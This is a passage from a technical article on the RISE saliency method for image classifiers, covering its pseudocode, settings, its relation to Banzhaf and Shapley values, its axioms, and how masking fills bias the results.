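The derivation assumed that every mask value was 0 or 1, but smooth masks also have values in between. RISE uses the same formula anyway, so a picture that shows a pixel at 30% brightness adds 0.3 of its score to that pixel's total. The result is an average score weighted by how visible the pixel was in each picture. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) defends the smoothing by arguing that importance is a matter of degree and that pixels near an important pixel are often important too. Smoothing leaves each pixel's average visibility at $p$, so the divisor is still 0.5.

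### Pseudocode

The following version produces a heatmap for every class the model knows.

```
function RISE(model, image, N = 8000, s = 7, p = 0.5):
    H, W   = height and width of image              # 224, 224
    cH, cW = H / s and W / s, rounded up            # 32, 32
    total  = zeros(number of classes, H, W)

    repeat N times:
        grid   = s × s array; each cell is 1 with probability p, else 0
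        big    = bilinear_enlarge(grid, (s+1)·cH, (s+1)·cW)   # 256 × 256
        dy, dx = random whole numbers below cH and below cW
        mask   = big[dy : dy+H, dx : dx+W]
        scores = model(image × mask)                # one query
        for each class c:
            total[c] = total[c] + scores[c] × mask

    return total / (N × p)
```

The paper rounds the cell size down. For 224 and 7 this makes no difference, but if the picture's side were 230, rounding down would make the enlarged mask too small for some positions of the window. The mask generator in DIANNA, an open-source explanation library, rounds up, as the pseudocode does.

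Programmers also have to decide when to apply the mask. Preparing a picture for ResNet50 usually includes subtracting an average colour. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that Petsiuk and colleagues apply the mask after this step. Hidden pixels therefore become the average colour, which is greyish. Masking the original picture instead would make them black, and could produce a different heatmap from the same masks.

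Published code differs in other small ways. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* squashes each class's output into the range from 0 to 1 separately, so the classes don't compete as they do under softmax. It also skips the division by $p$. Its documentation describes $p$ as the probability of hiding a cell, but the code uses it as the probability of showing one. The two probabilities are equal at the default of 0.5, but a user who set $p$ to 0.1 to hide a tenth of the picture would hide nine tenths of it.

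### Settings and cost

Each mask requires one query. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet50. They say only that they chose these numbers empirically, and Brunke and colleagues note that the paper does not explain its choice of settings. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are sometimes noisy even with this many masks, partly because RISE uses only a sample of the possible masks.

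Later users have mostly stayed close to these settings. Xplique, another explanation library, defaults to 4,000 masks, a 7 × 7 grid and $p = 0.5$. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* used 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) departed further, with 6,000 masks on a 6 × 6 grid and each cell visible with probability only 0.1. Because these choices affect the map, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that users report the number and size of their masks.

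DIANNA can choose $p$ automatically. According to DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image*, the program tries the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 masks each, and keeps the value that produces the largest variation in any one class's score. This is sensible because masks that all get the same score are uninformative, but the search adds 900 queries to the default 1,000.

The queries don't depend on one another, so a user with enough hardware can run them all at once. Sarpong and Commey call RISE "embarrassingly parallel" for this reason. Fong and Vedaldi's search can't be split up this way, because each of its 300 steps starts from the mask the previous step produced.

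### One set of queries for every class

RISE can produce a heatmap for every class from the same queries, because its masks don't depend on the class and the classifier returns scores for all its classes each time it runs. The "sheep" map weights each mask by the "sheep" score, and the "cow" map weights the same masks by the "cow" score. In code, a single matrix multiplication computes all the maps by multiplying a table of scores (classes by masks) by a table of masks (masks by pixels).

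*Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) notes that this can make up for the computation RISE needs in some situations, and that it applies to any method that doesn't tune its perturbations to one class. The sliding grey square has the same advantage. A search for the best mask has to start again for each class, because a mask that sharply lowers the "sheep" score doesn't help explain "cow".

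DIANNA's tutorial *Model Interpretation for Pretrained ImageNet Model using RISE* applies RISE to ResNet50's classification of a bee photograph. The program ran 1,000 masked copies through the network in about 46 seconds and computed maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. At that speed, 8,000 copies would take about six minutes. For the unmasked photograph, the network gave "bee" a probability of 92%, "cardoon" (a thistle-like plant) 4% and "fly" 1.6%, and the tutorial shows a map for each. Mapping the additional classes takes almost no extra computation, even for those with very low probabilities.

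### The sheep and the birds

Petsiuk and colleagues open their paper with two photographs that show why maps for more than one class are useful. One is the picture of sheep to which ResNet50 gave scores of 26% for "sheep" and 17% for "cow". The "cow" map marked the black sheep because masked pictures in which it was visible had higher "cow" scores on average than those in which other places were visible. The "sheep" map marked only the white sheep, so on its own it would have shown that the network missed one animal, but not that the network classified it as a cow.

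The other photograph shows two birds. The network scored it at 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person", although it shows no people. These scores add up to more than 100%, so this copy of ResNet50 must score each class separately instead of using softmax, and the high score for "bird" did not lower the score for "person". According to the "person" map, most of the evidence came from the bird on the left.

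This narrows the mistake down to one bird, but the map doesn't show which feature of the bird resembled a person. It could have been the outline, the posture or the colouring, which all occupy the same pixels. A developer could easily check the location by covering the left bird, running the network again and seeing whether the "person" score falls.

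## What quantity does a RISE heatmap estimate?

Each value in a RISE map averages the "person" scores of thousands of copies of the photograph, each about half hidden. Covering only the left bird and running the network again would instead show how the score responds to one change in an otherwise complete photograph. A region can therefore have a high value in the map even if covering it alone would not change the score.

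### Removing, watching and summarising

*Explaining by Removing*, by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, describes 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model output to measure, and how to summarise the results. If $f(S)$ is the output when only the cells in the set $S$ are visible, the first two choices determine $f(S)$ for every $S$. The third reduces that enormous list of values to something a person can read, usually one score per cell.

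| Method | What replaces a hidden part | Output watched | Score of a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A constant, such as grey or zero | Score for one class | Drop in the output when only that part is missing |
| LIME (images) | A constant, usually grey | Score for one class | Coefficient in a fitted linear model |
| KernelSHAP | Values taken from other inputs | Score for one class | Shapley value |
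| RISE | Zero | Score for one class | Average output when that part is visible |

In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter account of the framework, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) group occlusion, LIME for images and RISE as methods that differ only in their summary. This grouping treats a grey fill and a zero fill as the same, which is fair when comparing formulas. Researchers can change any one of the three choices and keep the other two. *Explaining by Removing* tests 80 combinations, 68 of them new. None of the other 25 methods in the framework uses RISE's summary.

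RISE usually records a probability. Recording the raw score before softmax would give a different map from the same masks, because a probability also depends on the scores of the rival classes. Sarpong and Commey use the raw score as their standard definition for classifiers. Other methods measure the model's error, which requires knowing the right answer.

### A constant plus an effect

RISE's summary for a cell averages the network's scores over only the pictures in which that cell is visible. Simple algebra relates this average to a comparison between pictures where the cell is visible and pictures where it is hidden.

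Suppose each cell is visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. Let $V_i$ be the average score when cell $i$ is visible, which is its RISE score, and let $H_i$ be the average when it is hidden. A share $p$ of the pictures show the cell and the rest hide it, so the average over all the masked pictures is

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = p\,V_i + (1-p)\,H_i$$

Subtracting this from $V_i$ leaves $(1-p)V_i - (1-p)H_i$, and therefore

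$$V_i = \mathbb{E}[f] + (1-p)\,(V_i - H_i)$$

The average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ and the factor $1-p$ are the same for every cell, so RISE ranks cells by the bracketed term alone.

The identity holds whether or not the cells are independent. If they are, the rest of the picture is the same on average whether cell $i$ is visible or hidden, so the bracket is the average effect of uncovering cell $i$. If neighbouring cells tend to appear together, the bracket also includes some of the neighbours' effects.

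In the four-pixel example, the average score was 0.5 and uncovering pixel $a$ raised the score by 0.8, so its RISE score was $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. The other three pixels had no effect, so they scored 0.5. A pixel that counted against the class would have scored less than 0.5, but still above zero unless the model returned zero whenever the pixel was visible.

The neutral value in a RISE map is therefore the average score of the masked pictures. A user can compute it from the scores RISE has already collected, subtract it from the map and divide by $1-p$ to get the effects. This seems worth doing because, if a program stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, the neutral value can be any colour, and the viewer can't tell a patch that has no effect on the class score from one that lowers it.

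Petsiuk and colleagues' smooth masks also contain values between 0 and 1. For these, the formula they use works out as

$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}[f] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f,\,M(u)\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}[M(u)]}$$

where the covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}$, measures how far the score and the pixel's visibility rise and fall together. The constant is still there.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee trained a model to predict from 12 facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and explained its predictions for 256 people in 30 ways. Explanations that used RISE's summary were far from all the others, while Shapley values were fairly close to most of them. The constant added to RISE's scores probably accounts for much of this result. The paper measured Euclidean distance, which treats an added constant as disagreement even when two explanations rank the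 facts identically.

### The Banzhaf value and a linear fit

When $p = 0.5$, every combination of the other cells is equally likely. If $F$ is the set of all $d$ cells, the effect of cell $i$ is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value. It generalises an index of voting power that Banzhaf published in 1964. A voter's index is the share of the ways the others can vote in which that voter decides whether the vote passes. *Explaining by Removing* notes that RISE is closely related to the Banzhaf value but disregards the combinations without cell $i$. Leaving them out doesn't change the ranking of the cells, because the RISE score is $\mathbb{E}[f] + \beta_i/2$.

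One of the paper's results appears to contradict this. In a test on 100 handwritten digits, Covert, Lundberg and Lee removed pixels in order of importance and measured how large the model's error became. With removed pixels set to zero, RISE's summary scored 9.51 and the Banzhaf value 5.64, where higher is better. The test uses only the order of the pixels, so the two scores would have been equal if both quantities had been calculated exactly over equally likely masks. The gap must come from how the researchers estimated them from samples.

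The Banzhaf value is also what a plain linear regression finds. Suppose someone fits the model

$$g(z) = b_0 + \sum_i b_i z_i$$

to the scores of all $2^d$ masked pictures, where $z_i$ is 1 if cell $i$ is visible and 0 otherwise, giving every picture equal weight and no penalty for complexity. The best coefficients are exactly $b_i = \beta_i$. *Explaining by Removing* credits this result to Hammer and Holzman (1992) and gives its own proof, which checks that the derivatives of the squared error are zero at these values. The intuition is simple. Over the full set of masks, the visibility of one cell is uncorrelated with that of any other, so the regression has nothing to disentangle. Each coefficient is just the average score with the cell minus the average without it.

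Changing the weights in this regression gives other methods. If only the full image and the images missing one cell have nonzero weight, the coefficients are the occlusion scores. With KernelSHAP's weights, they are the Shapley values. LIME lets the user choose the weights, so it can reproduce any of these methods, although its defaults give different coefficients.

RISE on a fixed grid therefore comes close to fitting a surrogate. Someone who knew $p$ and the average score could recover the coefficients from the map, use them to predict the scores of the masked pictures, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. For RISE's shifted, smoothed masks, the procedure would be only approximate, and the published method doesn't include such a check.

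Equal weights also mean that a RISE score measures a region's average effect in pictures that are about half hidden. With 49 cells and $p = 0.5$, about 95% of masks show between 18 and 31 cells, and fewer than one in 200,000 show 40 or more. A run of 8,000 masks will almost certainly include nothing close to the complete photograph. The Shapley value gives the same total weight to each possible number of other visible cells, from none to all, so nearly complete pictures count for much more. A RISE score applies to the original photograph only if the network responds to the region in much the same way there as in half-hidden pictures.

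### When either patch is enough, and when both are needed

Two tiny models show the benefits and drawbacks of the averaging. Each takes an input of three cells, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and ignores $C$. The OR model returns 1 if $A$ or $B$ is visible, and otherwise 0. The AND model returns 1 only if both are visible. The table lists the scores for $A$, $B$ and $C$ in that order, with $p = 0.5$.

| Method | $A$ OR $B$ | $A$ AND $B$ |
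|---|---|---|
| RISE | 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Occlusion, one cell at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the OR model, all four masks that show $A$ score 1, so RISE gives $A$ a value of 1. Four masks show $C$, and three of these also show $A$ or $B$, so $C$ gets 0.75. Occlusion gives every region 0 because hiding any one of them leaves the score at 1, which is the same problem as with the two patches of snow. RISE avoids this problem because many of its masks hide $B$, and the score then depends only on whether $A$ is visible.

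Although the AND model has the opposite structure, its RISE map is identical to the OR model's after the constants are removed. In voting terms, $A$ is decisive in the OR model when $B$ is absent and in the AND model when $B$ is present, and each happens half the time.

The original RISE scores do differ, but only because OR returns 1 more often than AND, and the scores can be equal if the models return other values. Suppose one model returns 0.5 if either $A$ or $B$ is visible and 0.1 if neither is, while another returns 0.7 if both are visible and 0.3 otherwise. For both models, RISE gives $A$ and $B$ 0.5 each and the third region 0.4. Covering $A$ in the complete picture would leave the first model's score unchanged but cut the second's from 0.7 to 0.3. A developer could not tell from the map which would happen, and with a real classifier this is often what the developer wants to know.

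No other way of assigning one number to each cell would solve this fully. Occlusion separates these two models, but it can't tell the OR model from one that ignores its input. The missing information is about pairs. For $A$ and $B$ it is the interaction

$$f(\{A,B\}) - f(\{A\}) - f(\{B\}) + f(\varnothing)$$

which is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. A negative interaction means that the cells can stand in for each other, and a positive one that they work together. Sarpong and Commey discuss the Shapley–Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to pairs and larger groups. RISE's queries already contain some of this information, since 8,000 masks on a fixed grid would include about 2,000 examples of each of the four ways to show or hide a given pair. But a 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, which can't be drawn as one heatmap.

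A cheaper check is to run RISE twice with different values of $p$ and recover the effects each time. The effect of $A$ is $1-p$ in the OR model and $p$ in the AND model. Raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 would lower it from 0.8 to 0.2 in the first and raise it from 0.2 to 0.8 in the second. As $p$ approaches 1, the effects become the occlusion scores, because all the other cells are nearly always visible. Averaging the effects evenly over all $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values, since

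$$\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{d-1-s}\,dp = \frac{s!\,(d-1-s)!}{d!}$$

is the Shapley weight of a set of $s$ other cells. Occlusion, RISE and Shapley values thus mainly disagree about how much of the rest of the picture should be visible when a cell is tested.

Fong and Vedaldi's two searches would also distinguish the OR model from the AND model. As with the photograph of two dogs, keeping either cell preserves the OR model's output, and both must be deleted to destroy it. The AND model needs both cells to preserve its output, so deleting either one is enough to destroy it.

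### Which axioms RISE satisfies

In a survey published in July 2026, Sarpong and Commey classify a broader range of attribution methods than the removal framework does, including gradient methods. They sort the methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input the method uses, which path it follows between the reference and the actual input, how it draws its perturbations, and what total it conserves as it passes credit back through the layers. Occlusion, LIME and RISE fall under the fourth. The removal framework seems more useful for explaining why these three disagree, because it treats the summary as a separate choice.

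The survey's main table lists which methods satisfy which axioms, which are properties that hold for every model. RISE satisfies linearity, which means that the map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps. Subtracting the "cow" map from the "sheep" map therefore gives the map for the difference between the two scores, without querying the model again. Linearity doesn't carry over from raw scores to probabilities, because softmax isn't linear.

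RISE is also symmetric, so two cells that the model treats interchangeably get equal scores, given enough masks to remove the sampling error. Because RISE uses only inputs and outputs, two networks that compute the same function get the same map, even if their internals differ. Sarpong and Commey attribute this last property to Grad-CAM only under certain conditions.

RISE clearly fails the completeness axiom, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the full picture and for the blank one. That difference is 1 in both three-cell models, but the RISE scores add up to 2.75 for OR and 1.25 for AND. Removing the constant and dividing by $1-p$, which leaves the Banzhaf values, corrects the total in these two cases but not in general. If a model needs three cells together, each has a Banzhaf value of 0.25, and the total is only 0.75. A RISE score therefore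 can't be read as a share of the output, as in "this patch supplied 30% of the sheep score".

The Banzhaf value replaces completeness with another property. If two cells are merged, so that they always appear and disappear together, the merged cell's value is the sum of the two original values. *Explaining by Removing* says that the better property may depend on the use, but favours the Shapley value overall because Shapley values divide up the whole output. Completeness adds little for someone who only wants to know where to look first.

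RISE gives irrelevant cells a score of zero only when the average score happens to be zero. Sarpong and Commey mark this property as conditional. Subtracting the average easily fixes the problem.

Even if a method satisfies every axiom in the table, its results depend on what it compares the input with. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two numbers, a kind of AND, where both numbers are 1. When the comparison input is two zeros, each number gets half the credit. When the first number is already 1 in the comparison input, integrated gradients, a white-box method, gives all the credit to the second, and neither answer is an error.

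Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their main choices. The OR model supports this, since occlusion and RISE give $A$ different scores and both are correct. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. For RISE, this would mean stating at least the output watched, the fill value, the grid, $p$, the number of masks and random seed, and any rescaling of the colours.

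### Separating support from contradiction

Effects can also cancel out when averaged. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is visible, and 0 otherwise. Uncovering $A$ raises the score by 1 if $B$ is hidden and lowers it by 1 if $B$ is visible, so the average effect is zero. RISE gives all three cells 0.5, as if the model ignored the picture. The Shapley values are also all zero.

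Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, proposes a way to keep such responses apart. The method takes two versions of an input that differ in one factor, such as the background, and reveals both in matching steps from the same blank state. At each step $t$, the program records the difference between the model's two scores, $r(t)$. The final difference $d$, with both versions fully visible, determines how to label the earlier ones:

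- If $d$ is large enough to matter, differences with the same sign as $d$ count as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction.
- If $d$ is negligible, any differences along the way count as fragility.

Averaged over the steps and the tested pairs, the three amounts add up exactly to the average size of the response:

$$E + C + F = \text{average of } |r(t)|$$

This would distinguish all the models above if the steps reveal $A$ before $B$. With and without $A$, the AND model's difference goes from 0 to 1, which is all evidence. The OR model's goes from 1 to 0, which is fragility. For the model that needs exactly one cell, it goes from 1 to −1, so the first step is contradiction. If $B$ comes first, the OR model shows no difference at any step, so the result depends on the order. "Fragility" is an odd name for a spare piece of evidence, and Lei You cautions that it describes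 the response without identifying the cause.

The labels matched behaviour in tests that measured it separately. In one test, Lei You trained 135 classifiers on forest cover data with an added factor whose effect could persist, vanish or reverse in a new context. Contradiction had a rank correlation of 0.987 with how often the effect actually reversed, compared with −0.207 for the total size of the response. Some agreement was expected because contradiction is defined by a change of sign, but the reversals were measured from held-out predictions, not with the revealing procedure.

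The headline result comes from an audit of 72 models on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with swapped backgrounds. The largest of the three components agreed with the observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, while response size alone agreed in 35.0%. The 35.0% mostly reflects the audit's design, because the cases were chosen to have nearly the same response size. Lei You also proves that no rule based on size can be right more than a third of the time if the three kinds of response are equally common and equally large.

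The audit used 18 queries per image, compared with 256 for RISE, which is a small fraction of the thousands that Petsiuk and colleagues used. Changing only how the pictures were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. Fragility more than quadrupled, while evidence barely changed. Much of a network's response to a partly hidden picture can therefore come from how it was hidden, and RISE's average does not separate this part from the rest.

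## What happens when part of an image is blanked out?

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a region means overwriting it with a fill such as black, grey or a blur. The network computes its scores from the fill as well as from the rest of the photograph. If the "sheep" score falls when someone covers a sheep's head with grey, the cause could be the missing head, the grey patch or both. This ambiguity is the central objection to RISE and every other method that hides parts of the input.

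The grey patch matters because a classifier is reliable only on pictures similar to those it was trained on. Researchers call any other input out-of-distribution. Training never corrected the network's outputs for such inputs, so those outputs can be arbitrary. A photograph half covered in grey blotches is out-of-distribution for many classifiers, and almost all of RISE's queries are pictures like this.

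### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term "missingness bias" for the systematic shift in predictions that the blanking itself causes. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. For a picture of a flatworm, ResNet50 then predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", even when they had removed only the least important squares. With half of each photograph blacked out, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter blacked out, most of the changed predictions were unrelated to the picture.

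Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that ResNet50's accuracy fell faster when they blacked out squares at random than when they started with the most important ones. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.181 for random squares and 0.340 for important ones. Important squares tend to touch and form a single blob, while random ones form a pattern that looks like a crossword or maze, and this pattern evidently reduced accuracy more than the loss of the object did.

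RISE also hides random parts of the image, but its blotches are about 37 pixels wide and have soft edges. Jain and colleagues found a weaker bias with very large squares, so RISE is probably less affected than their main experiment suggests, though they did not test it. They tested LIME by explaining ResNet50's predictions with eight different solid colours as the fill. The patches LIME ranked highest with one colour matched those for another colour little better than randomly chosen patches would have.

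### A tumour classifier that drifts towards "healthy"

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly answered "tumor" for a complete brain scan. When they blacked out regions unrelated to the tumour, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The classifier also drifted towards "healthy" across the dataset as they masked more of each scan, even when they spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. A heatmap built from these answers could mark an irrelevant corner of the scan as evidence of a tumour, because blacking out that corner lowers the "tumor" score.

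They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class with and without masking. If $p_c$ is the share of complete scans that it assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked scans, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The bias is zero when masking leaves the share of images assigned to each class unchanged. If a classifier labels half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37.

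The measure is simple to compute, but it is a rough guide. If masking turned ten "tumor" answers into "healthy" and ten "healthy" answers into "tumor", the share of each answer would not change and the bias would be zero. The measure can also count a reasonable response as bias. Completely black scans are identical, so the classifier has to give them all the same answer. If it had split the unmasked scans evenly between two classes, the bias would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69, whichever answer it gave. Hiding the tumour should also make a scan look healthier. The drift that remained when the central patches stayed visible is therefore more convincing evidence.

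### What each fill leaves behind or adds

A good fill would remove all the evidence in a region without adding new evidence, but none of the usual choices fully does this.

| Fill | What it leaves of the hidden region | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Its outline | Dark shapes with sharp edges |
| Mean grey | Its outline | Flat grey shapes |
| Blur | Its colours and coarse shapes | An unnaturally smooth patch |
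| Noise | Its outline | Speckled texture |
| Generated content | Whatever the generator can guess from the surroundings | New content, sometimes including the hidden object |

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared four of these fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They replaced only the bird and measured how often a classifier still named the right species. It was right for 92.3% of the original pictures, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out, 8.9% with generated background in its place and 4.4% with noise. Blur clearly leaves evidence behind. But the low figure for noise doesn't show that noise is the best fill, because a fill can also lower accuracy by misleading the classifier.

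Blurring is a particularly uncertain way to remove information. Brunke, Agrawal and George studied RISE's settings using a blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, which they said brings the class probability to about zero. But when Agarwal and Nguyen applied a blur of the same width to 2,000 whole photographs, the probability of the correct class still averaged 0.32. Jain and colleagues could roughly recognise the subjects of fully blurred pictures by eye. They found that blurring reduced missingness bias in ResNet50 but did not eliminate it, while filling with the average colour or random colours had much the same effect as black. Balasubramanian and Feizi found grey somewhat better than black, with an area under the accuracy curve of 0.240 for random squares.

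A solid colour can also be evidence for a particular class. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, blacking out a prairie grouse often led the network to answer "black grouse". The outline of the hidden region can be evidence too, since a hole in the shape of sunglasses suggests sunglasses. To measure this, they covered each object exactly, then cut the mask into quarters and swapped them between opposite corners. The rearranged mask hid the same area but left parts of the object visible, so the network should have done much better with it. For sunglasses and obelisks the improvement was small, and for T-shirts the network did worse, which suggests that it was using the outline. This is more of a concern for LIME than for RISE, because LIME's superpixels often trace objects and RISE's random blotches don't.

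Brunke and colleagues made RISE maps with five different fills: black, grey, white, blur and the average colour that Petsiuk and colleagues had used. Each map used 16,384 masks. They excluded any photograph whose maps still varied too much from run to run, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the differences they found. In one photograph, changing the fill changed how many people the map highlighted. In another, the map emphasised a bird's left wing with one fill and its feet with another.

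They conclude that RISE depends heavily on the fill. Their four photographs show that changing the fill can change a map substantially, but they don't report how often this happens. They also explain that a search for a neutral fill value is unlikely to succeed because networks such as ResNet50 add their own constants to the calculation, so even an input of all zeros can produce activations.

### What a single score misses

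A fill can change a classifier's other scores as well as the one being explained. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, studied this with three classifiers that each score 527 kinds of sound. The classifiers work on spectrograms, grids showing how loud a recording is at each pitch and moment, so researchers can mask the spectrograms like pictures.

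They first replaced each entire recording with silence, each pitch's average loudness, or random noise, and none of the three worked as an absence of sound. One classifier labeled silence "Silence" (0.61) and "Music" (0.27). Its usual top answer was "Mains hum" for the average loudness and "White noise" for the random noise. Another classifier's top answer for complete silence was "Music".

They then applied 9,600 partial masks to each of 1,100 recordings. They treated each set of 527 raw scores as a point in space and drew a line from the point for the fully filled recording, $v_{\text{fill}}$, to the point for the original, $v_{\text{orig}}$. The scores $v$ for a partly masked recording can then be split into a movement along the line and a sideways movement $v_\perp$ at right angles to it:

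$$v - v_{\text{fill}} = \tau\,(v_{\text{orig}} - v_{\text{fill}}) + v_\perp$$

The sideways part of the movement, $v_\perp$, averaged between 41% and 77% of the total movement's length, depending on the classifier and the fill. If uncovering the recording only restored information at a steady rate, $v_\perp$ would stay near zero while $\tau$ rose from 0 to 1. A method that records only one class's score, as RISE does, cannot detect this sideways movement.

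These percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because the two movements are at right angles and their lengths do not add up to 100%. For a single mask, a sideways part of 41% goes with 91% along the line, and 77% goes with 64%. Some sideways movement is also reasonable. If a recording contains speech and a barking dog, uncovering the speech first should raise the "speech" score before the "dog" score, which departs from a straight line. But the main direction of the sideways movement was specific to each pairing of classifier and fill, so the fill probably contributed.

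RISE is prone to this problem. For two of the three classifiers, the sideways movement was largest when about half the recording was visible, and with $p = 0.5$ most of RISE's masks leave about half of it visible. KernelSHAP gives such masks little weight, so García-Peguinho and colleagues expect the problem to affect it less with those classifiers.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

One reply to the objection is to make the altered picture look real. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replace the hidden region with content from an inpainter, a generative model trained to complete pictures. Their aim is to find the score the classifier would give on average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

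$$f_c(x_{\text{visible}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim G(\cdot \mid x_{\text{visible}})}\,[\,f_c(x_{\text{visible}}, \hat{x})\,]$$

Here $G$ is the inpainter and $\hat{x}$ is its suggestion for the hidden part. They combined this with a search for the best mask, similar to Fong and Vedaldi's. Across 1,971 photographs, their strongest inpainter produced maps with the smallest share of highlighted area outside the box people had drawn around the object. The search takes about a minute per photograph on one graphics processor and needs the classifier's gradients.

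Inpainting can also work with query access alone. Agarwal and Nguyen added it to the sliding grey square and to LIME, as well as to a gradient-based search. In one of their examples, the classifier gave a photograph a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". Greying out much of the background reduced this to 0.003, although the car was still visible. The drop was smaller when the inpainter filled in the background instead. They report that the modified methods were at least as accurate as the originals on three common tests and less sensitive to changes in their settings.

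Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter took 0.2 seconds per picture on a graphics processor. At that speed, filling in 8,000 masked pictures for a RISE map would add about 27 minutes. The results might also be poor, because RISE hides about half of every picture and inpainters need context. When Agarwal and Nguyen left only a bird visible and used the inpainter to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks there.

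Balasubramanian and Feizi point out a less obvious problem, which is that if someone hides a dog's snout, the inpainter may draw another snout. The "dog" score would hardly change, so the map would show the snout as unimportant. That correctly answers Chang and colleagues' question, because the rest of the dog made the snout predictable, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the classifier had used the snout.

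### Letting the network skip the gap

Some networks don't need a fill. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the hidden patches and ran the network on the rest.

The transformer often kept its original answer with large parts of the picture missing, and when it changed its answer, the new one was usually related to the old. In the flatworm example, it sometimes answered "sea slug". Since no fill colour was used, LIME's explanations no longer depended on one. The transformer had not been trained on incomplete sets of tokens, but retraining it on them made little difference.

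Balasubramanian and Feizi developed an equivalent for convolutional networks such as ResNet50, which slide small filters across the picture and need a complete grid. Their "layer masking" passes the mask through the network along with the picture. At each layer, it discards values from the hidden region and pads the edge of the visible part with averages of neighbouring values, so the filters don't respond to an artificial border. With this method, ResNet50's accuracy stayed above 70% when half of each picture's squares were removed.

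Both techniques change the network's internal calculation, so anyone who can only send it pictures can't use them. Dropping tokens also requires each patch to be either present or absent, which rules out RISE's soft-edged masks. Jain and colleagues found that transformers had less missingness bias than ResNet50 even with black squares, but choosing a transformer isn't enough to prevent the bias, since the tumour classifier that drifted towards "healthy" was also a vision transformer.

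### Giving "absent" a learned meaning

Training a network on masked images brings them into its training distribution. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with half the squares in each picture blacked out at random, and its answers then changed less readily when they hid unimportant regions. The main drawback is that an explanation of the retrained network's answers might not hold for the original network. Retraining therefore helps a developer who can deploy the new version, but not an auditor examining a classifier already in use.

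Training on blanked-out inputs also helps mainly with the fill used in training. Two of García-Peguinho and colleagues' classifiers differed only in whether they were trained on recordings with silent gaps. This training roughly halved the variation in sideways movement when the fill was silence (from 14.6 to 7.5), but made little difference with the other fills. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet50 trained with grey patches. It coped well with grey, but still seemed to recognise sunglasses from the mask's outline.

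Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take this approach further with a language model from the company Guide Labs. Throughout its initial training, the model learns to reconstruct words replaced by a special mask symbol, so the symbol comes to mean that there is no information at that position. They argue that hiding part of an input is a valid test only if training included such inputs, since otherwise the model is extrapolating. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a neutral result, because a model trained to reconstruct missing words may infer the hidden word from its context, much as an inpainter redraws the snout.

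### Correcting the scores afterwards

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy called MCal, which leaves the network alone and corrects its output. If $z$ is the list of raw scores for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

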